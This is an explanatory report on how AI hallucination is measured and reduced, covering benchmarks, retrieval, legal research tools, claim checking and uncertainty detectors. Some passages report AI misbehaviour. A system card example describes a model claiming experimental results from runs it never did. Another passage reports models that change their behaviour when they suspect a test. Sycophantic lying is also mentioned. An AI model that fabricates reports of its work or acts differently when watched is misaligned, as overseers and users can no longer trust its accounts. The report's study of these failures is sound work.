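A year earlier, the best of 36 models was Claude 4.1 Opus, with a net score of 4.8. Only three models scored above zero, so a program that declined every question would have come fourth. The two sets of scores are not directly comparable because in October 2026 Artificial Analysis launched version 1.1, which left out questions that had become too easy to tell models apart. Most models score lower on the new version, so the change cannot account for the rise in the top score, but a model's lower score on the new version does not show that the model got worse.

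Training on published test questions could also raise scores. Artificial Analysis keeps some of its questions private, and across 86 models the net scores on public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average. This is good evidence that such training does not drive the ranking as a whole, though a single model could still be an exception. Epoch AI suspects that it raised the SimpleQA Verified score of a version of Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

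Some scores include answers from more than one model. Anthropic's Fable models have safety filters that sometimes block harmless test questions. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* explains that evaluators could count a blocked question as a failure or let an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer it instead. The label "Default Fallback" beside the Claude scores on AA-Omniscience marks runs with such a substitute. This choice can affect the results of a hallucination test because an unanswered blocked question looks the same as an abstention.

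Press reports can add to the confusion. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) attributes its figure to Artificial Analysis, whose own page gives 11%. The 4.2% is close to both Gemini 4 Argon's rate and the share of all questions that Carbon answered wrong, so Voss may have mixed up the models or the denominators.

Neither benchmark estimates how often a model misleads people in ordinary use. Both consist of questions chosen because leading models often got them wrong, and most people's questions are easier. The selection can also disadvantage particular models. SimpleQA Verified and its predecessor were filtered using GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the remaining questions are partly ones that those four models got wrong.

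### Answers that should stick to a document

Many businesses care more about whether a model sticks to the text it is given than about what it remembers. In a faithfulness test, the model gets a document and a request, and the grader checks the response against the document alone.

Vectara, a company that sells search and question-answering software, runs a long-standing leaderboard of this kind. Each model has to summarise documents using only the information in them. A classifier that Vectara trained then scores whether each document supports its summary, and the hallucination rate is the share of summaries that fail. A model can do well on such a test by copying out a sentence or two, so the rate means little without the length of the summaries and the share of documents the model agreed to summarise, both of which Vectara lists.

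FACTS Grounding, which Google DeepMind published in December 2024, deals with unhelpful answers more directly. Its documents are up to 32,000 tokens long, and the requests include finding information and rewriting as well as summarising. Three judge models from different companies first decide whether a response adequately addresses the request. An inadequate response fails even if it is accurate. The judges then check whether the document supports the whole response. Using several companies' models limits the advantage a model might get from a judge in its own family.

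A newer test applies the same idea to professional work. Harvey, a legal AI company, worked with Artificial Analysis on a benchmark of 120 private legal tasks in 24 practice areas. Three judges grade each piece of work against a list of criteria and check it against the source documents. Work that meets every criterion but contains a material hallucination gets no credit. This is closer to how a law firm would treat a memo with an invented precedent, but the score doesn't separate hallucination from other reasons for failing.

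An assistant can pass a faithfulness test by repeating an outdated page, so these tests do not measure truth. Fan and colleagues object that they partly measure how well a model follows the instruction to use only the given text, which is a different skill from not making things up. The objection is fair, but it matters little to an airline that wants its assistant to follow that instruction.

### Long answers, one claim at a time

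A long answer may contain thirty true statements and two false ones, so marking the whole answer right or wrong loses most of the information. FActScore (Min et al., 2023) splits a generated biography into atomic claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information. "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867" becomes one claim about the place and one about the year. The score is the share of claims that Wikipedia supports.

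FActScore was limited to subjects that Wikipedia covers well. SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator released with LongFact in 2024, uses Google instead. It extracts the claims and has a model write a search query for each one. After five rounds of searching, the model decides whether the results support the claim. Fan and colleagues point out that the search tool returns only snippets of each page. SAFE can therefore reject a true claim because the supporting passage is in a table or footnote, or accept a false one because a snippet is ambiguous.

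Fan and colleagues built HalluHard to overcome these limits. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. After the tested model answers, another model playing the user asks two follow-up questions, one at a time, so each conversation has three turns. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

For everything except coding, the judging works as follows:

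1. A model extracts the atomic claims that come with a citation. The testers draw five at random from each answer.
2. A planning model searches the web for evidence on each claim. Each search returns five candidate sources, and the planner stops when it has enough evidence or after five searches.
3. The system fetches selected sources in full, including PDFs. It then keeps only the passages most relevant to the claim, up to about 1,500 words.
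4. A judge model decides whether the cited source exists and whether it supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination. A model that can search the web by itself handles the claims that remain undecided.

One answer cited the paper on SimpleQA for the claim that its questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper exists, but its designers required answers that do not change over time, so the claim failed on content. Such failures were far more common than invented sources. On research questions, Claude Opus 4.5 without web search failed the check on the source for 39% of claims and the check on content for 84%. (Giving the models web search lowered both figures but left many content failures.)

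To test the judge, Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students check more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions, which took around ten hours. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the students' consensus, and how often the students agreed with each other.

| Comparison | Does the source exist? | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
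| HalluHard's judge with the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| An OpenAI model with web search, with the students | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE with the students | 94.0% | 81.8% |

On content, HalluHard's judge did best of the three, but it beat SAFE by only about seven claims. Ten answers in one field are also weak evidence that it can be trusted on law and medicine. If all of its disagreements with the students were in the same direction, the measured hallucination rate would be off by 12 percentage points. Rates would still be high, but small differences between models would be meaningless.

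HalluHard also samples only claims with citations, so it misses false statements that have none, and it counts a true statement as a hallucination if the citation is wrong. Drawing a fixed number of claims from each answer stops a model from diluting its errors with easy statements, but it doesn't show how many errors the full answer contains. If 5% of claims are false and the errors are independent, an answer with 20 claims has a 64% chance of containing at least one. For coding, the judge instead assesses whole responses and counts a response as a hallucination if it contains an invented package, function or argument. The benchmark's headline average therefore combines rates per claim with rates per response.

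Testing over three turns shows how hallucination rates change during a conversation, which single questions cannot show. In the domains with citations, the rates rose, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in the first answer appeared again later. Fan and colleagues think the models build on their own earlier mistakes. In coding, the rate fell, apparently because the follow-up questions narrowed the task.

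In a separate experiment with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues compared obscure but real artworks and papers with made-up ones. The models abstained more often on the made-up ones and hallucinated more often about the real ones. Tests that use made-up names are easy to build because any confident answer must be wrong, but they will tend to make models look more reliable than they are on the obscure facts people ask about.

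### Developers' own figures

Developers publish test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 1 September, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards. On the public AA-Omniscience questions, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the error bars. Whether Mythos 5.1 appears more reliable than Mythos 5 therefore depends on whether a reader looks at accuracy or at the number of false statements.

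The net score in the card is 0.57, or 57 on the scale that Artificial Analysis uses, where Fable 5.1 has 46. Both figures could be right, because the card appeared before version 1.1 of the benchmark and covers only the public questions. The gap is a reason not to compare system card scores with leaderboard scores, even when the model and the benchmark name are the same.

Anthropic also tests for kinds of hallucination that a quiz cannot detect. In an automated audit, one model puts the model under test through about 4,100 simulated situations, and another scores its behaviour. The scores include one for misrepresenting the contents of files, tool results or earlier messages, and one for claiming that an unfinished task is complete. Mythos 5.1 did better than earlier models on both. For an agent that issues refunds, these errors may matter more than getting a date wrong.

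The card gives an example from an early version of Mythos 5.1. In a chat where it couldn't run code, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game, proposed two strategies and reported that one "wins decisively" in its runs, though it had run nothing. A tool that translates the model's internal activity into words produced the description "fabricated-but-plausible experimental summary" for the passage. If that translation is right, the model had some internal representation that the result was invented, which makes the case closer to lying than to an honest mistake. Anthropic tests for knowing falsehoods separately with MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model will contradict its own stated beliefs under pressure. Mythos 5.1 did worse on it than other recent Claude models.

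The audit scores are useful mainly for comparing models. Anthropic warns that their absolute values are hard to interpret because they depend on which situations the auditors chose, and that the mix of simulated situations does not match the mix in real deployments. The judge, Mythos 5, was a close relative of the model under test. An airline could not use any of these figures to estimate how many false statements to expect per thousand customers.

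Changes in what developers report can also make it hard to compare results over time. Anthropic's April 2026 card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, had sections on factual hallucinations in several languages and on questions with false premises. The honesty section of the September card has neither, so readers cannot compare the two models on these measures.

In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticised the card for the next model, Mythos 5.2, for a different omission. According to cheema, the card gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changes when it suspects a test. In 43% of the audit transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1, readings of the model's internal activity suggested that it was treating the situation as a test and letting this affect a substantive choice. The criticism concerns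 the alignment audit in general, but it also applies to hallucination. If a model is more careful about facts when it suspects a test, its audit scores will overstate how careful it is with customers.

### Invented citations in court

Court records provide evidence of hallucination in real use. Voss reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had identified 1,598 US court cases involving citations fabricated by AI, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one of them, the court imposed sanctions of more than $110,000 after attorneys submitted 15 non-existent cases and eight invented quotations. The exact count deserves some caution because the same article is confused about Gemini's rate.

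The count shows that invented citations reach courts and that the consequences can be expensive. It does not show that models have become more likely to invent them, because that would require a denominator, such as the number of filings that lawyers drafted with AI, which nobody knows. If that number was 100,000 at the earlier date and a million at the later one, the share with a known fabrication fell from 0.2% to 0.16%. If it grew only to 400,000, the share doubled to 0.4%.

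The numerator is uncertain as well. A case enters a tracker only if someone notices the fabrication, a court or opponent puts it on record, and the people who run the tracker find it. All three become more likely as judges learn what to look for. Each case also requires a model to fabricate a citation and a lawyer to file it without checking. The count could therefore rise even as a model improved, if lawyers came to trust it more and check it less.

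### Why rankings differ between tests

A model can rank much higher on one measure than on another from the same run. *Behold Mythos!* reported that in June 2026 Claude Fable 5 ranked first on AA-Omniscience for both accuracy and net score, but 15th for how rarely it answered wrongly when it lacked the correct answer. Its higher accuracy made up for its tendency to guess in the net score.

The ranking of models by hallucination rate can reverse from one test to another. When Jackson and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, it had an accuracy of only 16% but one of the lowest hallucination rates, 26%. GPT-5 with reasoning had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. On HalluHard, however, Haiku 4.5 hallucinated more than GPT-5 with reasoning, 80% against 65%.

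The most likely explanation is that the two tests differ in how much they let models abstain. The AA-Omniscience prompt gives the model the option to decline, and Haiku often did. HalluHard requires a detailed answer with citations, and Fan and colleagues found that models abstain much less in long answers than in short ones. A model that knows little then has to write several paragraphs anyway. This difference may also explain why Fan and colleagues conclude that more capable models hallucinate less, while Jackson and colleagues find that general capability does not reliably predict a low hallucination rate.

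The ranking of models also depends on the subject. On the coding part of HalluHard, Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated less than GPT-5.2 with reasoning (26% against 32%), but it hallucinated more on legal cases (45% against 34%). Giving both models web search reversed their overall ranking. In the original AA-Omniscience results, the top models in the six fields came from three different companies.

An airline choosing a model for its assistant would learn more from a faithfulness test on documents like its own refund rules than from either of these rankings. If the assistant can also issue refunds, the airline needs to know how often it claims to have issued one when it hasn't, and neither test measures that.

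## Giving the model sources and checking its citations

An assistant that can read the airline's refund rules does not have to rely on what it learned about them in training. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system looks up documents when a question arrives and gives them to the model with the question. Web search works the same way but uses the open web instead of a fixed collection. Both methods should help most with facts that appeared rarely or never in training, but each step between the question and the citation can fail.

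### From the question to the citation

The system first turns the customer's message into a search query, and a poor query can retrieve irrelevant material. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) asked legal research tools whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash. The answer depended on negligence law, but one tool retrieved material about motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases.

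The search then ranks documents by how well they match the query. A keyword search looks for shared words. An embedding search turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and picks the texts whose numbers are closest to the query's. Neither method tests whether a document answers the question. When Magesh and colleagues asked a tool for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, it returned a real case by another judge in which the plaintiff's surname was Luther.

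A page can also match the query and still be wrong. Search Engine Journal's *The AI Slop Loop* describes how Perplexity, an AI search engine, reported a September 2025 Google update that never happened. Both citations led to AI-generated posts on marketing agencies' blogs.

Because documents are often long, the system usually cuts them into passages and keeps the few that best match the question. If an airline's page offers a bereavement discount in one paragraph and rules out claims after travel in the next, a cut between the two can leave the model with only half the rule.

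The model then writes an answer from the question and the passages, but it may overlook the passage that matters. In *SealQA*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) placed one useful document among distractors that only looked relevant. When the useful document came first, GPT-4o-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly with 12 distractors after it and 4% with 30. A stronger model, GPT-4.1-mini, fell only from 33% to 30%.

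Finally, the model or a separate program attaches citations. A citation can lead to a real document that does not support the claim. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) attributes this partly to the search, which selects documents that are similar to a text, whether or not they prove it.

The customer sees only the answer. *PAVE* (2026) points out that users often cannot tell whether a wrong answer came from the search, an overlooked sentence, contradictory passages or an inference the evidence does not support.

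### What search achieves

On short factual questions, search removes most errors. Fan and colleagues cite a score of 95.1% on SimpleQA for GPT-5 with reasoning and web search, which is close to the maximum because about 3% of the benchmark's questions are faulty.

In February 2026, the best configuration on the HalluHard benchmark was Claude Opus 4.5 with web search. Its average hallucination rate was 30%, compared with 60% without search. The table gives the rates for the two models that HalluHard tested both with and without search.

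| Domain | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Coding | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search helped most where the models had done worst without it. GPT-5.2's rate on legal cases and Opus 4.5's on coding rose slightly, but both changes are small enough to be chance.

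Search prevents bad references much better than it prevents misreported content. On research questions, search reduced the share of claims with a nonexistent or mismatched source from 39% to 7% for Opus 4.5 and from 28% to 6% for GPT-5.2. The share whose content the source did not support fell from 84% to 30% for Opus 4.5, but only from 74% to 52% for GPT-5.2. Content errors persisted partly because many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results. Opus 4.5 also cited more encyclopaedias and GPT-5.2 more research papers, so the gap between them may be due more to the sources they cited than to how carefully they read them.

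Repeated bad references probably explain only a small part of the rise in hallucination over a HalluHard conversation. GPT-5.2 without reasoning repeated 34 of its 166 incorrect first-turn references, but Opus 4.5 repeated only 10 of 256. Fan and colleagues counted repeats for seven models, and five of them repeated fewer than one in ten. None of the seven had web search, so it is unclear whether a new search at each turn would stop the repetition.

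Two tests of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, found claims that the cited pages did not fully support. The start-up Oumi tested the overviews on SimpleQA's questions for the *New York Times*. According to The Indian Express' *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, accuracy rose from 85% to 91% after Google upgraded the underlying model, but more than half of the accurate answers linked to pages that did not fully support them. Google objects that SimpleQA contains errors. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis checked 98,020 claims from overviews on trending topics against the cited pages. WashU (2026) reports that about 11% were unsupported or contradicted by those pages.

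Oumi's "more than half" refers to answers and the university researchers' "11%" refers to claims, so both can be true. The researchers' figures imply about 13 claims per overview. If each claim had an independent 11% chance of lacking support, 78% of overviews would contain at least one unsupported claim.

In medicine, reviewers recommend retrieval more often than they test it. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* (Heydari and Alavi, 2026) found that retrieval was among the remedies its 21 sources named most often, but only five of those sources reported experiments or model evaluations.

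### When the search results are bad

SealQA tests models on questions for which Google returns conflicting pages or no page with the right answer. Six researchers spent eight months writing the questions and refined each one until several models repeatedly failed on it. The table shows accuracy on its 254-question set.

| Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 63.8% |
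| GPT-5-mini | 16.9% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0% | 20.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 13.8% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.4% | 11.0% |

Adding search halved DeepSeek-R1's accuracy. The drop was largest on questions whose answers never change, from 33% to 15%, while accuracy on questions whose answers change quickly rose slightly, from 6% to 8%. Poor search results seem to have displaced correct answers the model would otherwise have given from memory.

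The comparison between models is not quite fair, though. The GPT models used ChatGPT's built-in search, while Pham and colleagues pasted Google results into DeepSeek-R1's prompt. When they did the same with GPT-4.1, its accuracy was 14.6%, slightly worse than with no search. Some of DeepSeek-R1's loss may therefore come from the way it received the results. The GPT-5 models may also have had an advantage, because Pham and colleagues tested them after publishing the questions and could not stop them from finding the dataset online.

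Better search would solve only part of the problem. When the researchers gave models only pages that supported the right answer, GPT-4.1 answered 48% of the questions correctly, DeepSeek-R1 49% and o3-mini 57%. The questions are hard for people too. Five researchers with unlimited use of Google and 15 minutes per question averaged 39% on a sample of 50. The scores are a poor guide to ordinary use, but they show that a model can be given the right page and still get the answer wrong.

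### Legal research tools

Some vendors have claimed that retrieval almost eliminates hallucinations. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked legal citations, and a Thomson Reuters executive said that RAG reduced hallucinations in the company's Westlaw tool "to nearly zero".

Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, tested these claims in spring 2024 with 202 questions, which they registered in advance so that they couldn't choose them based on the answers. Eighty questions covered general legal research, 70 concerned differences between jurisdictions or changes in the law, 30 asked for simple facts, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers graded every answer by hand, and a separate grader agreed with them on 85% of a sample of 48 answers.

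An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claims. It counted as incomplete if the tool declined, did not address the question or gave no citation for its main claims. The last column below shows hallucinated answers as a share of accurate and hallucinated answers combined.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among complete answers |
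|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did when it had no documents to draw on. But Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters product, had a hallucination rate as low as that of Lexis+ AI only because it gave so few complete answers.

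Many of the errors involved real cases. Westlaw's tool cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the court held. Another of its answers said the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which a state court cannot do. A lawyer who checked only that the cited cases existed would miss such errors.

The researchers compared the retrieved documents with the answers to estimate what had caused the hallucinations. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinations from Lexis+ AI and 20% of those from Westlaw's tool. Faulty reasoning contributed to 28% of those from Lexis+ AI and 61% of those from Westlaw's tool. Better search would therefore have helped Lexis+ AI more than Westlaw's tool, which needed a model that interpreted its sources more accurately. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging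 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more chances to contain an error.

The vendors disputed the results. The first version of the study had tested Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's tool, and a Thomson Reuters spokesperson told Law360 (*Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*) that the researchers had used the wrong product for researching cases and statutes. According to LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024), the researchers had asked for access to the Westlaw tool several times and Thomson Reuters had refused. The company later gave them access, and the Westlaw tool hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two.

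Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests showed about 90% accuracy on the questions its customers ask, and that the study included types of question it rarely or never sees. Both sides could be right, since Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions and do not claim that their rates apply to everyday use. Even at 90% accuracy, one answer in ten would be inaccurate, and nobody outside the company can check that figure because the reply did not include the test questions or answers.

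LexisNexis' *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* defends the narrower promise that the tool's linked citations lead to real documents. Nothing the study found contradicts this. Magesh and colleagues object that a tool could meet that standard by linking to *Brown v. Board of Education* in response to every question.

LexisNexis had released a newer version by then, and these rates are now mainly of historical interest. But the questions are still hard. Fan and colleagues took 200 of HalluHard's 250 legal questions from this study. Even with web search on, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 hallucinated about a third of the claims they made on the legal questions.

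### Checking the answer after it is written

A system can also check a draft before the user sees it. Most methods split the draft into claims and compare each with evidence, as HalluHard's judge does. The evidence comes from documents the system already has or from a new search. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026), the system then keeps supported claims, corrects contradicted ones, and qualifies or removes those that the evidence does not settle.

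*Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) tested automatic checking on 64 claims made by models with access to tools. Of these claims, 21 were unsupported. Checking reduced the number of errors by a net 10, or 16 percentage points, and turned no correct answer into a wrong one. Because the sample was small, the true rate at which checking makes correct answers wrong could still be as high as 4.6%.

In a related experiment on 33 unsupported claims by a Qwen model, the model corrected all 33 when the check returned evidence against them, but changed none when the check returned no information. An airline's software therefore needs a rule for claims on which the search finds nothing, rather than leaving it to the model to withdraw them.

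A system that checks claims also needs a way to handle the ones that fail. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compared three ways of doing this on the same 7,926 claims, 3,014 of which an automatic verifier had flagged.

| Treatment of flagged claims | Claims left in the answers |
|---|---|
| Delete them | 62.0% |
| Replace them with text from the source where possible, otherwise delete | 71.6% |
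| Rewrite them where possible, otherwise replace or delete | 79.3% |

Deletion is simple but removes more than a third of the claims. Rewriting preserves more, though only 913 of the 3,014 flagged claims got a rewrite that passed the final check. These figures measure how much survives, not how much of it is true. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends reporting both the claims that gained support and the share of originally supported content that remains, because a method that deleted everything would leave no false claims.

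Checking delays the answer because the system has to finish a draft first. *SoK* (2026), a survey of such systems, estimates that this roughly doubles the time an answer takes. Checking can be cheap, though. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for AI-written research reports, describes a checker that costs $0.95 per 1,000 claims, or about a cent for an answer with ten. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) reduces the cost by using a small model to approve claims when its confidence is above 99% and sending only the rest to a large model.

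A cheap checker also makes mistakes. DEER's checker correctly judged 77.0% of a sample of ordinary claims and 88.5% of a set designed to contain unsupported claims. In the ordinary sample, 82 of 100 claims were supported, so a checker that approved everything would have scored 82%. Suppose a checker like DEER's wrongly rejects 23% of supported claims and catches 88.5% of unsupported ones. Given 1,000 claims, of which 100 are unsupported, it would flag about 89 unsupported claims and 207 supported ones. Deleting everything it flagged would remove more than two supported claims for each unsupported one.

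### Hallucinations that sources cannot cure

A checker cannot correct a claim if the truth is missing from the documents it searches. If the airline never wrote down what happens when a partner goes bankrupt, the assistant can only abstain or guess. *SoK* also warns that a system that must attach evidence to every claim may attach irrelevant evidence.

If the documents are wrong, checking can make matters worse, because the false claim then has a citation that supports it. Someone who checked Perplexity's story about the Google update would have found other websites repeating it. An outdated help page has the same effect on a smaller scale.

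Claim-by-claim checking can also miss what an answer leaves out. Lexis+ AI cited a Missouri case as its source for a law against sleeping on state-owned land. The case does describe that law, but the court struck it down, which the answer did not mention. A checker that read only the matching passage might well approve the claim.

Some claims can't be checked against a document such as a web page or policy. When an airline's assistant tells a customer that it has issued a refund, the airline's software has to look for the refund in the booking database.

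## Detecting uncertainty and declining to answer

When no document can settle a claim, a system can still estimate how likely it is to be wrong and abstain if the risk is too high. The signals it can use depend on who runs the model. An airline that uses a hosted model always sees the text of the answers, sometimes sees the token probabilities, and almost never sees the activations (the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text). A firm that runs an openly available model on its own computers can use all three.

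### Asking the same question ten times

The best-known way to detect guessing from answers that change between runs is semantic entropy, the subject of *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. It has four steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question. The main experiments used ten, at a temperature of 1.
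2. Group the answers by meaning. A second model checks whether two answers imply each other in the context of the question. If they do, they belong to the same group.
3. Estimate the probability of each group, P(C_i), by adding up the probabilities of its answers and rescaling so that the groups total 1.
4. Compute the entropy over the groups: SE = −Σ_i P(C_i) ln P(C_i).

If the token probabilities are unavailable, P(C_i) can simply be the share of samples in each group, which worked about as well.

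Suppose an airline's assistant answers a question about the refund window ten times. Six answers say 90 days, three say 60 and one says 30. Then:

SE = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

The score would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and ln 10, or 2.30, if all ten differed in meaning. Without the grouping step, ten differently worded answers that all meant 90 days would also score 2.30.

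Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of tasks and models, using only models from 2023. It predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79. Entropy over exact wordings and a classifier trained on the models' activations each scored 0.69, and asking the model whether its own answer was true scored 0.70.

Some of the remaining errors come from how the method groups answers. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service gave the full date in some answers and only the year in others, and the method counted this as disagreement. Li and Du add that the order in which the method compares answers can change the groups.

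### Errors that repeat every time

Now suppose all ten samples give the same outdated refund window. They form one group with a probability of 1, so the semantic entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0. A correct answer that the model gives every time also scores 0, so semantic entropy can't be used to distinguish the two, a limit that Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how well semantic entropy detects errors that a model repeats consistently. They drew 15 samples per question and called an error self-consistent if every sample meant the same as the model's most probable answer. Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on other errors. The low scores follow almost automatically from the definition, because samples that all mean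 the same have a semantic entropy of about zero.

Tan and colleagues tested nine models with 1 to 72 billion weights and found that inconsistent errors became much rarer as models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common. If that pattern continues, repeated sampling will catch a shrinking share of errors.

Estimates of how often hallucinations repeat across samples vary with the model, the data and the denominator. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that about 12% of one Llama model's hallucinations were identical in all ten samples. *Semantic Energy* (2025) finds that in some datasets, nearly half of the answers that keep the same meaning across samples are wrong.

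A related problem in long answers is that once a model has written one false claim, the text that follows builds on it, and new samples tend to agree with one another. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) compared the first fabrication in a run with those directly after it, using four small Qwen models. The later fabrications were nearly four times as numerous, and their semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower.

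### Stated confidence and token probabilities

Sampling ten answers takes about ten times as much compute as sampling one. Prompting the model for a confidence estimate, or reading the token probabilities of the answer it has already given, takes less compute than repeated sampling.

The usual summary of the token probabilities is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ_i ln p_i)

Here N is the number of tokens in the answer and p_i is the probability the model gave to token i. A higher perplexity means lower confidence. If an answer has four tokens, three with a probability of 0.9 and one, the number of days, with a probability of 0.2, its perplexity is 1.62. If the same doubtful number is in a 20-token answer whose other tokens all have a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is only 1.20, close to the 1.11 of an answer with no doubtful token. Perplexity can therefore miss doubt about the one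 token that matters when the answer is long. It can also be high for a fact the model has learned well, because the probability is split among several good ways to phrase it.

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on the same answers from four openly available models with 3 to 14 billion weights. The table gives the AUROC range across the four models for some of the detectors that do not need activations.

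| Method | Question answering | Answers from retrieved documents | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.62–0.68 | 0.60–0.68 | 0.51–0.56 |
| Probability of "False" when asked to judge its own answer | 0.68–0.77 | 0.54–0.73 | 0.59–0.64 |
| Perplexity | 0.67–0.76 | 0.62–0.74 | 0.54–0.64 |
| Contradictions between five samples | 0.63–0.74 | 0.61–0.71 | 0.59–0.70 |
| Semantic entropy with five samples | 0.59–0.66 | 0.51–0.61 | 0.52–0.56 |

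Stated confidence performed poorly, and on summaries it was barely better than chance. Perplexity, which can be computed from a single answer, beat semantic entropy on question answering for all four models. Semantic entropy did much worse here than in the *Nature* tests, perhaps because Li and colleagues used half as many samples and included multiple-choice questions. Its original AUROC of 0.79 is a poor guide to its performance in other settings.

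*From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) shows that sampling and token probabilities miss different hallucinations, and it combines the two by using token probabilities from the samples already drawn to compute semantic entropy. Hallucinations that are consistent across samples and have high token probabilities remain hard to catch.

*When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, 2026) tests a more elaborate way of asking a model for its confidence. The model first lists the pieces of information it needs to answer the question, then rates its confidence in each from 0 to 1. It answers if the average is at least 0.90 and otherwise abstains. Across 11 models and 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, the method reduced wrong answers from 13.1% to 8.9% of all questions.

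The gate declined about one question in eight, and Şenol classifies 69% of those abstentions as lost value. The share of all questions answered correctly fell from 86.9% to about 78.6%, a loss of roughly two right answers for every wrong one avoided. Each question also took three prompts instead of one.

### Probes on internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations. The simplest kind is linear. For token i, it computes

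p_i = σ(w · h_i + b)

where h_i is the list of activations at one layer, w and b are numbers learned from labelled examples, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. This adds almost nothing to the cost of generating an answer.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as a model writes them. To get labelled examples, they had models write long answers, then had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for each name, date or citation and label it as supported or not. On Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy adapted to long answers. Adding small trainable adapters to the model raised the AUROC to 0.90, but this risks changing what the model writes.

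The labels are imperfect. A human annotator agreed with 84% of the labels in a sample of 50. When Obeso and colleagues inserted known errors into Wikipedia passages, the labelling system caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items. The AUROC measures agreement with these labels, so it may differ from how well the probe detects actual falsehoods.

Probes work best on data similar to their training data. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, one probe scored 0.74 to 0.81 on question answering, better than stated confidence, perplexity and semantic entropy on every model. But it had been trained on other questions from the same datasets, and several other methods that read activations scored close to 0.6. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) found that detectors trained in one domain failed to generalise to others.

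*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes on Llama-3.3-70B had AUROCs above 0.95 on the kinds of statement they were trained on, and transferred well among several types of factual truth. They failed on sycophantic lying, in which a model says what the user wants to hear. Probes trained on every kind of data at once scored high on all of them, so a probe can cover many domains if its developer has examples from each.

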